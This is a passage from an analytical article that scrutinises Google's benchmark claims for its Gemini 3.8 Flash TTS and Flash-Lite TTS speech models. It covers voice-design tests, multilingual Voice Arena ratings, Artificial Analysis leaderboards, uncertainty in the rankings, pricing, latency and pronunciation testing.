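Hume's separate questions were useful because the system with the cleaner audio doesn't always produce the more fitting voice. *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026), which covers another model with voice design, describes two tests. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro judges whether each clip matches its instruction, yes or no. In the other, people compare five models blind and vote on both their general listening impression and how well the voice follows the instruction. StepAudio 3 Gen came first in the human test with an Elo rating of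 1,668.5, but that rating alone doesn't show whether listeners preferred its voices because they fit the instructions or because they sounded pleasant.

The 2025 test also suited Octave. Octave bases its delivery on the meaning of the script, so dialogue written to match the description gave it extra information about the voice. In *Requesting the Hume Octave model*, a request to add Octave to a public speech arena, the user jerhadf wrote that Octave works best with a voice description. A test with plain text and no descriptions might have been less favourable.

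The wording of the descriptions also matters. One of Octave's example prompts, "gruff goblin auctioneer with a Cockney accent", combines a vocal texture, a character, a job and an accent. If the voice is gruff but the accent is wrong, a rater who can give only one score has to decide how much the accent matters. Separate scores for each trait avoid this problem, so Google's accent score is helpful.

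*InstructTTSEval* (2025), an automatic benchmark, tests how well speech models follow three kinds of instructions. The most explicit specify features such as pitch, speed and emotion. Others describe a style more freely, and the most abstract give only a role and a situation, from which the model has to work out how the person would sound. In English, a Hume system's score fell from 83.0 on the explicit instructions to 75.3 on the freer descriptions and 54.3 on the roles, according to the *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026).

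Which model ranks first can also depend on the kind of description a company tests. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* reports English results on the same benchmark. JoyAI's voice design model ranks first on explicit instructions with 84.4, but a competitor, FireRedTTS3-Instruct, leads on roles by 72.0 to 63.4.

The same could happen with Google's 0.6-point lead. In the earlier example, where accents made up 10% of the overall score, cutting their share to about 6% would tie Flash TTS and ElevenLabs. Cutting it further would put ElevenLabs first, even with the same voices and the same listener opinions.

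### Competitors outside the table

Google claims first place on the whole benchmark but shows only two competitors. Fish Audio, whose S2 model did well in Hume's July tests, is not one of them. When Hume launched the controllability leaderboard on 17 September, it announced that Fish's voice design model had won nearly every head-to-head comparison, according to a post listed by Plushcap.

That result doesn't necessarily contradict Google's claim. Head-to-head wins and a score such as 71.4 may measure different things, and Flash TTS may have overtaken Fish when it joined the leaderboard. Hume also announced new scores and two new scoring metrics for its speech leaderboard on 23 September, the day of Google's launch. But if Fish scored between 70.8 and 71.4, Google's lead over second place would be even smaller than its table shows.

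ElevenLabs has also released a newer speech model, Eleven v4. *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) announced it on 28 September, five days after Google published its comparison with Voice Design v3. On Hume's overall speech leaderboard in October, the fast version, v4 Turbo, scored 0.91, compared with 0.71 for ElevenLabs v3 and 0.92 for Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS. Those scores don't measure voice design, but a gain of less than one point on the Voice Design Benchmark would put ElevenLabs ahead of Google.

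## Voice Arena: listener preference in seven languages

In Google's table of Voice Arena results, one of the two 3.8 models ranks first in each of the seven languages. The lead over the best outside competitor ranges from 2 points in Hindi, which is effectively a tie, to 184 points in Japanese and Arabic.

### Who runs Voice Arena

Voice Arena describes itself on Hugging Face as an independent lab that evaluates voice AI across the world's languages. It lists TTS leaderboards for the same seven languages as Google's table. The June report spells the name as one word, but it covers six of the seven languages and describes the same kind of blind test. The Hugging Face page, Google's table and the June report almost certainly refer to the same organisation.

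Voice Arena's Hugging Face profile doesn't name an owner. It may be linked to Josh Talks, an Indian media company that also tests voice AI, though the evidence below doesn't prove that Josh Talks owns it. *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*, by Bezzam, Banga and colleagues, announced a joint project between Voice Arena and Hugging Face on speech recognition in Hindi and Indian English. Shobhit Banga co-founded Josh Talks. The company's AI arm helped launch an evaluation platform called Voice of India in August, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026). In *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?*, Josh Talks used a benchmark of the same name to test an ElevenLabs speech recogniser.

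Voice Arena states that nobody can pay to change, delay or hide a result. But it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies, since it offers private evaluations and builds datasets to fix weaknesses found in its tests. Its first dataset is for speech recognition, and it is working on training data for TTS. A company that trained on such data could expect to do better on Voice Arena's leaderboards, possibly with larger gains there than elsewhere.

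Neither Google nor Voice Arena has said publicly whether Google is a customer. If Google's table dates from the launch, Voice Arena's listeners must have heard the 3.8 models before the public could use them. Early access is common and doesn't imply favouritism. But a developer that can test several versions privately can release the one that listeners like best, which tends to inflate its score.

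### How the listeners vote

The listeners are native speakers whom Voice Arena has vetted. They vote blind on two readings of the same sentence, and they can declare a tie. According to the June report, the sentences come from four categories:

- conversation and AI assistants
- customer support, including booking codes and confirmations
- media and entertainment, such as narration and commentary
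- education and other explanatory content

Listeners can also tag a clip with any of seven defects and write a comment. In June they commented on 49% of their votes. Some comments point out a wrong flight number or a missing word, so the listeners could probably see the script.

VoiceArena doesn't report how many people voted or which voice it chose for each model. A thousand votes from ten people are weaker evidence than a thousand from 500, because the ten may share unusual tastes. The choice of voice can also affect the result, as it did in Hume AI's tests.

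### The June results and the effect of ties

The June study is a useful baseline because it measured Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS before its successors were released. It compared nine models in 44,387 votes. VoiceArena ranked them by their share of wins, excluding ties. The last column below instead counts each tie as half a win for each model.

| Model | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties | Score with ties as half wins |
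|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 6,851 | 1,031 | 4,855 | 86.9% | 72.8% |
| ElevenLabs v3 | 5,300 | 2,156 | 5,284 | 71.1% | 62.3% |
| Sarvam Bulbul-V3 | 823 | 726 | 924 | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Fish Audio S2 Pro | 403 | 548 | 851 | 42.4% | 46.0% |
| Cartesia Sonic-3 | 3,192 | 4,720 | 4,947 | 40.3% | 44.1% |
| OpenAI gpt-4o-mini-tts | 3,025 | 4,597 | 5,070 | 39.7% | 43.8% |
| MiniMax Speech 2.8 HD | 1,976 | 3,013 | 3,148 | 39.6% | 43.6% |
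| xAI Grok TTS | 2,775 | 4,611 | 5,280 | 37.6% | 42.8% |
| Microsoft Dragon HD Omni | 2,360 | 5,303 | 5,005 | 30.8% | 38.4% |

Gemini 3.1 won 86.9% of the matchups that had a winner. VoiceArena describes this as winning nearly nine out of ten "decisive matchups", which is correct, but a reader could easily take it to mean nearly nine out of ten of all matchups. Gemini 3.1 won 54% of all its matchups, tied 38% and lost 8%. If ties count as half wins, its score is (6,851 + 4,855/2) / 12,737, or about 73%.

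The nine models rank in the same order with or without ties, but the gaps between them are very different. Gemini 3.1 leads ElevenLabs v3 by 15.8 percentage points without ties and 10.5 with them. On the Elo scale, an 86.9% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 329 points over a typical opponent, and a 73% score to about 171.

Leaving out ties shows which model listeners prefer when they have a preference. Counting them is more useful to a company deciding whether to switch, because a tie means the listener wouldn't have noticed the change.

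Win rates also depend on a model's opponents. Bulbul-V3, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, ranks third, but it appeared in only 2,473 matchups, while most of the others appeared in more than 12,000. Grok had about that many in Hindi alone, so Bulbul may have competed mainly or only in Hindi. If so, its third place doesn't show how it would do in Japanese or Arabic. VoiceArena advises caution about Sarvam's result because it received fewer votes.

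### What listeners punish

The defect tags give some idea of why models lose.

| Defect | Clips tagged | Share of those clips that won |
|---|---|---|
| Severe mispronunciation | 10,641 | 5.1% |
| Invented content | 5,236 | 8.3% |
| Missing word | 4,044 | 10.2% |
| Robotic voice | 16,873 | 10.5% |
| Irregular pacing | 10,499 | 11.6% |
| Noise or distortion | 3,748 | 17.1% |
| Mild mispronunciation | 16,222 | 18.1% |
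| No defect | 45,689 | 45.1% |

A tie does not count as a win in these percentages, so they look low even for good clips. The average for all clips was 30%, so a clip with a severe mispronunciation was about one-sixth as likely to win as an average clip.

VoiceArena concludes that reliability now matters more than naturalness, and that listeners forgive imperfect pronunciation but not wrong words. Listeners' defect tags only partly support this. Mild mispronunciation hurt a clip's chance of winning the least, and severe mispronunciation and invented content hurt it the most. But naturalness still matters a great deal, since clips with a robotic voice won about as rarely as clips with a missing word, and listeners tagged a robotic voice more than any other defect.

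The tags may also exaggerate how much each defect matters. Listeners voted and tagged clips in the same evaluation, so someone who had already decided against a clip may have looked harder for faults in it.

Listeners tagged 2.7% of Gemini 3.1's clips for invented content, compared with 4.3% for ElevenLabs v3 and 10.4% for Grok. Only Fish Audio's S2 Pro had a lower rate, at 2.2%. Gemini 3.1 also kept its lead in customer support, where scripts include codes and reference numbers, winning 87.2% of decided matchups, almost exactly its overall rate.

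VoiceArena calls such structured content a "universal failure" and reports a defect rate of 52.2% for customer support, the highest of the four categories. But judging from its totals, listeners tagged about 49% of all clips. If both figures measure the share of clips with at least one tag, customer support was only slightly worse than average.

### Google's scores

Google DeepMind gives the following ratings. A dash means there is no result.

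| System | English | Japanese | Brazilian Portuguese | Vietnamese | Modern Standard Arabic | Hindi | Mexican Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | 1061 | 1232 | 1104 | 1135 | 1204 | 1106 | 1152 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS | 1087 | 1152 | 1134 | 1156 | 1181 | 1076 | 1146 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 1051 | 1148 | 1094 | 1099 | 1135 | 1086 | 1092 |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 1068 | – | 1080 | – | – | 1104 | 1089 |
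| ElevenLabs v3 | 986 | 1048 | 1040 | 1043 | 1020 | 1052 | 1015 |
| OpenAI gpt-4o-mini-tts | 940 | 975 | 946 | 839 | 911 | 843 | 880 |

Voice Arena calculates its ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, but its profile doesn't specify the scale or how it counts ties. Without knowing both, readers can't safely use the usual Elo formula to convert a rating gap into an expected preference.

The ratings in Google's table look like standard Elo ratings that count ties as half wins. The June votes allow a rough check, because Gemini 3.1 and OpenAI's model appear in both sets of results. If the main models faced each other about equally often, the June votes put Gemini 3.1 ahead of OpenAI's model on the standard Elo scale by about 190 points if ties count as half wins, or about 370 if the calculation excludes ties. In Google's table, the lead averages 193 points over the same six languages. Gemini 3.1's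 lead over ElevenLabs v3 is about 75 points in the June votes with ties as half wins, or about 150 without ties, and it averages 71 in Google's table.

The next table converts the most important gaps into expected scores on that basis. An expected score is the percentage of wins plus half the percentage of ties.

| Language | Flash TTS over Gemini 3.1 | Flash-Lite TTS over Gemini 3.1 | Better 3.8 model over best outside competitor |
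|---|---|---|---|
| English | +10 (51%) | +36 (55%) | +19 over Cartesia (53%) |
| Japanese | +84 (62%) | +4 (51%) | +184 over ElevenLabs (74%) |
| Brazilian Portuguese | +10 (51%) | +40 (56%) | +54 over Cartesia (58%) |
| Vietnamese | +36 (55%) | +57 (58%) | +113 over ElevenLabs (66%) |
| Modern Standard Arabic | +69 (60%) | +46 (57%) | +184 over ElevenLabs (74%) |
| Hindi | +20 (53%) | −10 (49%) | +2 over Cartesia (50%) |
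| Mexican Spanish | +60 (59%) | +54 (58%) | +63 over Cartesia (59%) |

If 100 listeners compared Flash TTS with Gemini 3.1 in Japanese and 40 heard no difference, as in the June study, about 42 would prefer the new model and 18 the old one. In English, with the same number of ties, the split would be about 31 to 29. Flash TTS is a clear improvement for a Japanese audiobook, but few people listening to an English one would notice the upgrade.

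On average across the seven languages, Flash TTS scores 41 points higher than Gemini 3.1, and Flash-Lite TTS, the cheaper of the two new models, scores 32 points higher.

### What "top positions" covers

Google claims its two new models "secure top positions" in these languages. Flash TTS ranks first in Japanese, Arabic, Hindi and Mexican Spanish, and Flash-Lite TTS ranks first in English, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. They take the top two places in five languages. In English, Flash TTS is third, behind Cartesia's Sonic 3.6, and in Hindi, Flash-Lite TTS is fourth of six, behind Gemini 3.1.

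Without the 3.8 models, Gemini 3.1 would rank first in the table in every language except English and Hindi, where Cartesia would lead. Google's leads with the new models are also smallest in those two languages.

Flash-Lite TTS beats Flash TTS in three languages, which is surprising because Flash TTS costs more and supposedly has better audio. The test may not give Flash TTS much chance to show its strengths. Google promotes it for voice design, two-speaker dialogue, and steady intonation and pace across sentences, but listeners who hear one sentence at a time can't judge how steady a voice is over a chapter. Voice Arena also splits its leaderboards by type of use, including customer support and media. Those results could show whether Flash TTS does better on narration, but Google published only the totals.

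### The missing competitors

Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 is Google's closest competitor in all four languages where it has a score. It has no score in Japanese, Vietnamese or Arabic, where Google's leads look largest. The missing scores probably explain part of the difference. Without Cartesia, Google's lead would be 101 points instead of 19 in English, and 54 instead of 2 in Hindi.

Cartesia has also improved quickly. In June, its older Sonic-3 won 40.3% of decided matchups, compared with 71.1% for ElevenLabs v3. Sonic 3.6 now leads ElevenLabs v3 by 40 to 82 points in all four languages where both have scores.

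Five of the nine companies in the June study have no model in Google's table. Most of their models were weak overall, but a weak model can still do well in one language. Grok, for example, won 61.9% of its decided matchups in English, compared with 37.6% overall. Bulbul-V3 would be a natural competitor in Hindi, where Google's lead over Cartesia is negligible. The table also omits Inworld, which Google included in both of its Hume AI tables, and Speechify and Alibaba, whose models led Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in August.

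The table includes Eleven v3, which was soon out of date. Staniszewski and Dabkowski report that about 75% of listeners preferred Eleven v4 to competing models in blind tests. That is ElevenLabs' own figure, but it is a good reason not to treat Google's leads over v3 as current.

In April, Google promoted Gemini 3.1 with its Artificial Analysis rating instead. Voice Arena is a sensible choice for showing performance in several languages. It is also the leaderboard where Gemini 3.1 won by a wide margin in June. Gemini 3.1 had fallen to third on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard by August.

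### How certain the ranks are

Voice Arena publishes confidence intervals and a range of possible ranks for each model. Google's table leaves out both, along with the number of votes and the date.

On Artificial Analysis's August leaderboard, one model with 2,565 samples had an uncertainty interval of plus or minus 13 points, and another with 1,300 samples had plus or minus 16. Grok had between 1,490 and 2,653 appearances per language in the June study, so Voice Arena's intervals for established models may be similar. New models often have fewer votes and wider intervals.

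If two ratings each have a margin of 13 points, the gap between them has a margin of about 18. By that standard, most of the gains over Gemini 3.1 are probably real, including all those in Arabic, Vietnamese and Mexican Spanish. Flash TTS's 10-point gains in English and Brazilian Portuguese could easily be due to chance. So could Flash-Lite TTS's 10-point loss in Hindi and its 4-point gain in Japanese.

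The first places in English and Hindi are also uncertain. In English, Flash-Lite TTS's 19-point lead over Cartesia is about equal to the margin of error. In Hindi, Flash TTS leads Cartesia by 2 points, and distinguishing a gap that small from a tie would take about 70,000 direct comparisons between the two models. The entire June study had 44,387 votes across nine models.

Some leaderboards account for this uncertainty in their rankings. TTS Arena's *Ranking* describes a system that orders models by the lower end of their confidence intervals, so a model with few votes can't reach first place through lucky early wins. Under that rule, Flash TTS could lose first place in Hindi if it had even slightly fewer votes than Cartesia.

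### Comparing languages

Flash TTS has a rating of 1232 in Japanese and 1061 in English. The two ratings aren't comparable because each language has a separate leaderboard.

VoiceArena's June report makes a similar mistake by treating Gemini 3.1's higher win rate in Japanese (91.5% of decided matchups, compared with 80.9% in English) as a sign that multilingual ability is central to the model's design. A simpler explanation is that its competitors were worse at Japanese than at English, so Gemini 3.1 could have won more often in Japanese even if it spoke both languages equally well. Microsoft's model won 48.6% of its decided matchups in English but only 12.6% in Japanese, where listeners tagged 42.6% of its clips as robotic. Grok's win rate fell from 61.9% in English to 27.5% in Japanese.

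Invented content also varied by language. Listeners tagged it in 1.4% of Grok's English clips and 18.0% of its Arabic clips. VoiceArena links this to the fall in Grok's win rate, but other weaknesses must have contributed, because Grok did worst in Japanese and Portuguese, where the rate of invented content was about 10%, lower than in Arabic.

English listeners also seem to have found the models harder to tell apart. If Gemini 3.1 appeared about as often in each language as Grok did, around half of its English matchups ended in a tie, compared with around a third in Japanese. Ties narrow the gaps between ratings when they count as half wins. Google's small English lead may therefore partly reflect how good most English TTS has become, while in Japanese and Arabic many listeners can still hear differences between models.

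## Artificial Analysis's two preference arenas

Artificial Analysis announced that Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS had entered its Provider Voice Arena in second place. The result covers English only. As in Voice Arena, listeners choose between two clips, but the provider board had 92 models on 2 August, while Google's Voice Arena table has six. The launch claims include no rank for Flash-Lite TTS on the provider board, or for either model in the Controlled Voice Arena, where every model speaks in the same cloned voices.

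### How the voting works

Artificial Analysis hides the models' names until after the vote and presents the clips in random order. Listeners must play a minimum part of each clip before voting, and they can't declare a tie. Artificial Analysis also sets every clip to the same loudness, because people tend to prefer the louder of two recordings.

The texts cover customer service, entertainment, general knowledge and voice assistants, and some include codes or long numbers. Artificial Analysis generates each model's reading of a text once and plays that recording to all listeners. This lets it check the clips in advance, but a bad recording counts against the model every time it is played. Hume AI reduced that problem in its July test by having each system read each prompt three times.

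Most of the votes come from a paid panel and the rest from the public. The English panel consists of native speakers living in the United States or the United Kingdom. Artificial Analysis compares the two groups' rankings as a check. A screened panel should give steadier results than an open website, where anyone can vote without listening properly. But the English ratings reflect British and American taste, so a business with customers in India or Nigeria can't assume that those customers would choose the same model.

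The provider board sets its scale by fixing one model's rating at 1,000. In August, that model was Zonos-v0.1, in 72nd place. New models get extra matchups so they are rated quickly, and a cap stops any one opponent from dominating their results. Old and new votes count equally. When a maker substantially updates a model, the new version starts with no votes, so it can't benefit from its predecessor's popularity.

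### Liking a voice and liking a model

In the Provider Voice Arena, each model speaks in up to eight of its maker's own voices, two for each combination of male or female and American or British. Both voices in a matchup have the same gender and accent. Artificial Analysis picks neutral voices that feature prominently in the maker's product or documentation, and makers with many voices can request particular ones.

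Listeners may therefore vote for a voice rather than for the model behind it. Suppose two models are equally good at pronunciation, pacing and emotion, but one company hired actors with more appealing voices, and listeners prefer its clips 60% of the time. By the Elo formula, its model would lead by 70 points, roughly the distance between first and twelfth place on the August board. That lead would reflect a real preference for the clips, but it would not mean that the model is better at turning text into speech.

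This is less of a problem than in Hume AI's July test, where each model normally had one voice, because a single grating voice has only a limited effect on an average of eight. But averaging doesn't help if all of one company's voices are more pleasant than its competitors'. Letting companies request voices also favours those that know which of their voices people like.

The Controlled Voice Arena removes most of this difference. Its purpose, according to Artificial Analysis' *Best Controlled Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models*, is "isolating model quality from voice selection". Professional speakers recorded eight English voices, and every model clones them, so the two clips in a matchup imitate the same person.

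When cloning a voice, some models accept the full recording, but others take only 5 to 15 seconds of it. A model that clones poorly can lose even if its built-in voices are excellent. Listeners also vote for the clip they prefer, whether or not it is closer to the original speaker. A model could therefore gain votes by making an ordinary voice slightly richer, which a narrator who wanted an exact copy would consider a fault.

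The provider board is the right one for a business that plans to use one of Google's built-in voices, because the business gets the voice and the model together. Second place on that board is weak evidence for a publisher that wants to clone its own narrator, and the controlled board is more relevant there.

The Controlled Voice Arena also covers nine languages besides English, with two cloned voices in each and native speakers as voters. The nine include Japanese, Portuguese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, which are the six non-English languages in Google's Voice Arena table. Results for the 3.8 models in the Controlled Voice Arena would be a useful second test of Google's multilingual claims, especially in Japanese and Arabic, where Cartesia had no score.

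### Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS from April to August

Google's previous model held second place from April until at least late June and was third by early August. The table shows its position alongside the leader's on Artificial Analysis's main board. A dash means the figure is not available.

| Date in 2026 | Leader | Leader's rating | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Inworld Realtime TTS 1.5 Max | – | 1,211, second |
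| By early June | Inworld Realtime TTS 1.5 Max | 1,208 | 1,204, second |
| 3 June | Alibaba Fun-Realtime-TTS | 1,219 | 1,214, second |
| 22 June | Alibaba Fun-Realtime-TTS | 1,224 | 1,222, second |
| 20 July | Alibaba Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus | 1,237 | – |
| 2 August | Speechify Simba 3.2 | 1,229 | 1,212, third |

The April rating comes from Google, and the rank comes from the news site Tokenfeed. On 3 June, when only 24 points separated the top five models, Artificial Analysis announced the change of leader in *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026). The July figure comes from 凤凰网科技's *阿里千问发布语音合成大模型Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS，登顶Artificial Analysis榜首* (2026).

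Gemini 3.1's rating stayed between 1,204 and 1,222 throughout. The margin of error is 13 points, so chance could explain most of that movement, and there is no sign that listeners came to like the model less. It fell to third because two models that listeners preferred came out in July.

Gemini 3.1's rank also depended on which models were on the board. Fun-Realtime-TTS, the leader in June, was missing in August. If it had stayed on the board at 1,224, Gemini 3.1 would have been fourth with the same rating.

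### Reading intervals and rank ranges

Artificial Analysis listed these top five models on 2 August, with the range of places that the votes support for each.

| Model | Rating | 95% confidence interval | Possible places | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simba 3.2 | 1,229 | 1,213–1,245 | 1–2 | 1,632 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus | 1,227 | 1,211–1,243 | 1–3 | 1,611 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 1,212 | 1,199–1,225 | 3–5 | 2,978 |
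| Luna TTS | 1,205 | 1,190–1,220 | 3–8 | 1,600 |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.5 | 1,202 | 1,188–1,216 | 3–9 | 2,457 |

Simba 3.2 led Qwen by 2 points, which predicts that listeners would prefer it 50.3% of the time. Each rating had a margin of error of 16 points, so either model could have been the one listeners preferred. Speechify could truthfully advertise first place, but the lead gave customers no reason to choose Simba over Qwen.

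The ranges of possible places are narrower than the rating intervals suggest. Gemini 3.1's interval reaches 1,225, well inside Simba 3.2's, yet its best possible place is third. This is probably because each interval describes a model's distance from Zonos, whose rating is fixed at 1,000. If voters happened to judge Zonos a little harshly, every other model's rating would be too high by a similar amount, and the gaps between those models would hardly change.

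The sample counts support this explanation. SpaceXAI TTS had 561 samples and a margin of 19 points. ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2 had 7,476 samples, about 13 times as many, which would normally cut the margin to about 5 points, but its margin was 11. Much of the uncertainty must come from a source that extra samples for one model don't reduce, which is consistent with uncertainty about Zonos. Overlapping intervals on this board therefore don't always mean a tie, and the rank ranges are a better guide.

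### Second place in September

Ranks don't show how far apart the models are. In August, the second-place model was 2 points behind the leader and 15 points ahead of third place.

To come second, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS had to overtake at least one of Simba 3.2 and Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus. If both were still on the board and their ratings had barely changed since August, it needed at least about 1,227 points. That is 15 more than Gemini 3.1 had in August, and with that lead the new model would be expected to win about 52% of comparisons between the two. The true improvement could be much larger, but its size can't be determined from second place alone.

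A new model's first rating is also less reliable than its later ones. Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus had 1,237 points at its launch on 20 July and 1,227 two weeks later. That drop is within the margin of error, but such drops are expected because companies are most likely to announce a rating when luck has raised it.

Several companies claimed first place within a few weeks of Google's launch. In late August, Cartesia announced that Sonic 3.6 led both of Artificial Analysis's boards, according to Compare the Cloud's *Sonic-3.6 takes both Artificial Analysis TTS leaderboard positions for Cartesia*. Cartesia also cited a 92% win rate in English against its closest competitor, which would be a lead of about 424 points on the Elo scale. The whole August board spanned only 420 points from first place to 92nd, so the 92% figure almost certainly comes from a different test or a different way of counting.

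Alibaba released Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS on 23 September, the same day as Google's models. Five days later, 华尔街见闻's *全球权威AI评测平台：阿里语音合成大模型能力得分全球第一* reported that the model ranked first in the Controlled Voice Arena with 1,177 points. ElevenLabs launched Eleven v4 that day too, and Staniszewski and Dabkowski describe it as "Ranked #1 by Artificial Analysis". Both claims could be true if the two models led different boards, or the same board at different times.

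By late November, Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Plus led the provider comparison with 1,349 points. The comparison also included Eleven v4, StepAudio 3 TTS and Simba 3.5, none of which had been on the August board. If both Qwen and Eleven v4 have overtaken Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, it ranks third or lower. Artificial Analysis did not mention either Gemini 3.8 model in its summary of the comparison, so second place is best treated as a launch result, not Google's current position.

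### Why the top rating rose by 120 points

The highest rating on the provider board hardly rose between April and August, but later jumped to 1,349. Artificial Analysis gives no reason for the jump, but there are three plausible ones.

The new models may simply be better. A 120-point lead would mean listeners prefer Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Plus to Simba 3.2 about 67% of the time. Speechify, StepFun, Alibaba, ElevenLabs, Cartesia and Google all released new models after early August, and some clearly improved, as Eleven v4 Turbo did on Hume AI's leaderboard.

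The company may also have shifted every rating by fixing a different model at 1,000. Amazon's Polly Neural had 879 points in August. Even with no new votes, fixing it at 1,000 instead of Zonos would have added 121 points to every rating and put Simba 3.2 at 1,350.

A third possibility is that the votes became more consistent. Inattentive listeners vote more or less at random, which pulls every model's win rate towards 50% and narrows the gaps between ratings. Simba 3.2's August rating predicted that it would beat Zonos 79% of the time, while a rating of 1,349 predicts 88%. If about a quarter of the August votes had been random and better screening had removed them all, Simba 3.2's rating would have risen by the full 120 points with no change in its speech.

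The older models' ratings would help distinguish these explanations. If Gemini 3.1 still has about 1,212 points, the new models are better. If it and the weakest models have all gained 120 points, the scale has moved. If the votes became more consistent, models above 1,000 would have gained points and those below would have lost them.

Voice Arena's English results give reason to doubt that better speech explains the whole jump. Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, Flash-Lite TTS and Sonic 3.6 are only 10 to 36 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 there, while on Artificial Analysis, Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Plus's November rating is 137 points above Gemini 3.1's August rating. Qwen isn't in Google's Voice Arena table, so it could be much better than the other new models, but a change in the scale or the voting probably accounts for part of the difference. Until that is clear, subtracting an August rating from a November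 one is not a reliable way to measure progress.

### Price

Artificial Analysis converts every company's pricing into dollars per million characters of text, which is about 20 hours of speech at the speaking rate it assumes. These are its August figures for Gemini 3.1 and some of the main competitors.

| Model | Price per million characters | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Kokoro 82M | $0.70 | 1,055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS | $9.20 | 1,037 |
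| Simba 3.2 | $10.00 | 1,229 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | $18.30 | 1,212 |
| Inworld Realtime TTS-2 | $20.80 | 1,189 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus | $27.60 | 1,227 |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.5 | $49.00 | 1,202 |
| ElevenLabs Eleven v3 | $100.00 | 1,173 |

Gemini 3.1 had a higher rating than Eleven v3 and cost less than a fifth as much. It cost twice as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS but was rated 175 points higher, a gap at which listeners would be expected to prefer it 73% of the time. When Google launched Gemini 3.1 in April, it promoted the model's place in Artificial Analysis's "most attractive quadrant" for quality and cost. By August, Simba 3.2 had a higher rating than Gemini 3.1 and cost less.

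Artificial Analysis bases the Gemini price on Google's batch rates, which are discounted for work that doesn't need an immediate response. It does this for models priced by the token, a small unit of text or audio. Tokenfeed reported Google's standard prices for Gemini 3.1 as $1 per million text tokens and $20 per million audio tokens. If a second of speech takes 25 audio tokens and batch processing halves the bill, a million characters costs $18.30, which matches the table.

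At the standard rate, the same speech would cost about $36.60. An audiobook publisher can use the batch rate, but a telephone agent can't, because it has to answer immediately. For the agent, Gemini 3.1 would have been more expensive than Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus.

Artificial Analysis calculates subscription prices from the cheapest plan that includes at least a million characters, assuming that the customer uses 80% of the allowance. A customer who uses only 40% pays twice as much per character. Between early June and August, the price of Sonic 3.5 rose from $39 to $49, while the price of Inworld's Realtime TTS 1.5 Max fell from $35 to $26.

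Alibaba made the largest cut, reducing its TTS prices by about 70% on the day Google launched the 3.8 models, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里千问发布Qwen-Audio-3.1系列语音大模型，全线降价最高达95%* (2026). If the full cut applied to Qwen's Plus model, its price fell from $27.60 to about $8.30 per million characters, less than the August price of Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS.

In November, Artificial Analysis named Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Plus, StepAudio 3 TTS and Simba 3.5 among the models with the best combinations of quality and price. It didn't name either Gemini 3.8 model, though the list may not be complete. Qwen had the highest rating, so a Gemini model would have to cost less than Qwen to compete on value on this board. Flash-Lite TTS, the cheaper of Google's two, is more likely to do so.

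### Speed

For a voice agent, the important delay is the time between sending the text and hearing the first sound. Artificial Analysis calls this time to first audio, and includes any silence at the start of the clip. If the first piece of audio arrives after 100 milliseconds but begins with 250 milliseconds of silence, the measured time is 350 milliseconds. If a model can't send audio in pieces, the measurement continues until the whole clip has arrived.

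The company tests each model once a day with 12 texts of 20 to 700 characters and publishes the average response time over seven days. An average suits this purpose because callers notice slow replies, and a few very slow ones raise the average. ElevenLabs gives medians for Eleven v4 Turbo, and a few slow replies would barely affect a median.

Latency figures also depend on where the measurement starts. Staniszewski and Dabkowski report a median of about 100 milliseconds for the Turbo model's own processing and about 150 milliseconds until speech begins. In their chart, competing models range from 262 to 814 milliseconds. For the Flash version of Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, 凤凰网科技 reported about 300 milliseconds until the first piece of audio arrives, not counting any silence at the start of that audio. The makers' figures can't be compared directly with each other or with Artificial Analysis's averages.

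Google describes Flash-Lite TTS as the faster of its two new models, but its launch claims don't include time to first audio for either. Arena votes don't reflect this delay because listeners hear finished recordings, so a developer building a voice agent should check it separately before choosing a model.

Publishers producing long recordings care more about throughput, the number of characters a model converts per second. In November, Polly Neural was the fastest model in the comparison at 1,148 characters per second, more than 80 times the speed of ordinary speech. It could produce a 500,000-character audiobook in just over seven minutes, but in August it ranked 87th of 92 in listener preference.

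## Artificial Analysis's pronunciation test

Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS debuted in first place on Pronunciation Robustness, Artificial Analysis's test of whether models read difficult text correctly. By 2 December, Fish Audio's S3 Pro had taken the lead.

### How the test works

Every model reads the same set of English sentences in a single US English voice. Each sentence has one or more marked passages, and each passage has a list of accepted pronunciations that includes American and British variants. The passages fall into four categories.

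| Category | Examples | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Words whose reading depends on context | "Wound" as an injury, or as the past tense of "wind" | Which pronunciation fits the sentence |
| Shorthand | 6'2", 1 tsp of sugar | Which words the symbols stand for |
| Exact sequences | .env.local, a.chen@ucsf.edu | How to speak the whole string without changing it |
| Difficult names and terms | Arkansas, façade | A pronunciation that the spelling doesn't make obvious |

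A model needs to expand shorthand but read exact sequences as written. It should read "tsp" as "teaspoon", but if it reads "env" in a file name as "environment", a listener who types what they heard will get the wrong file.

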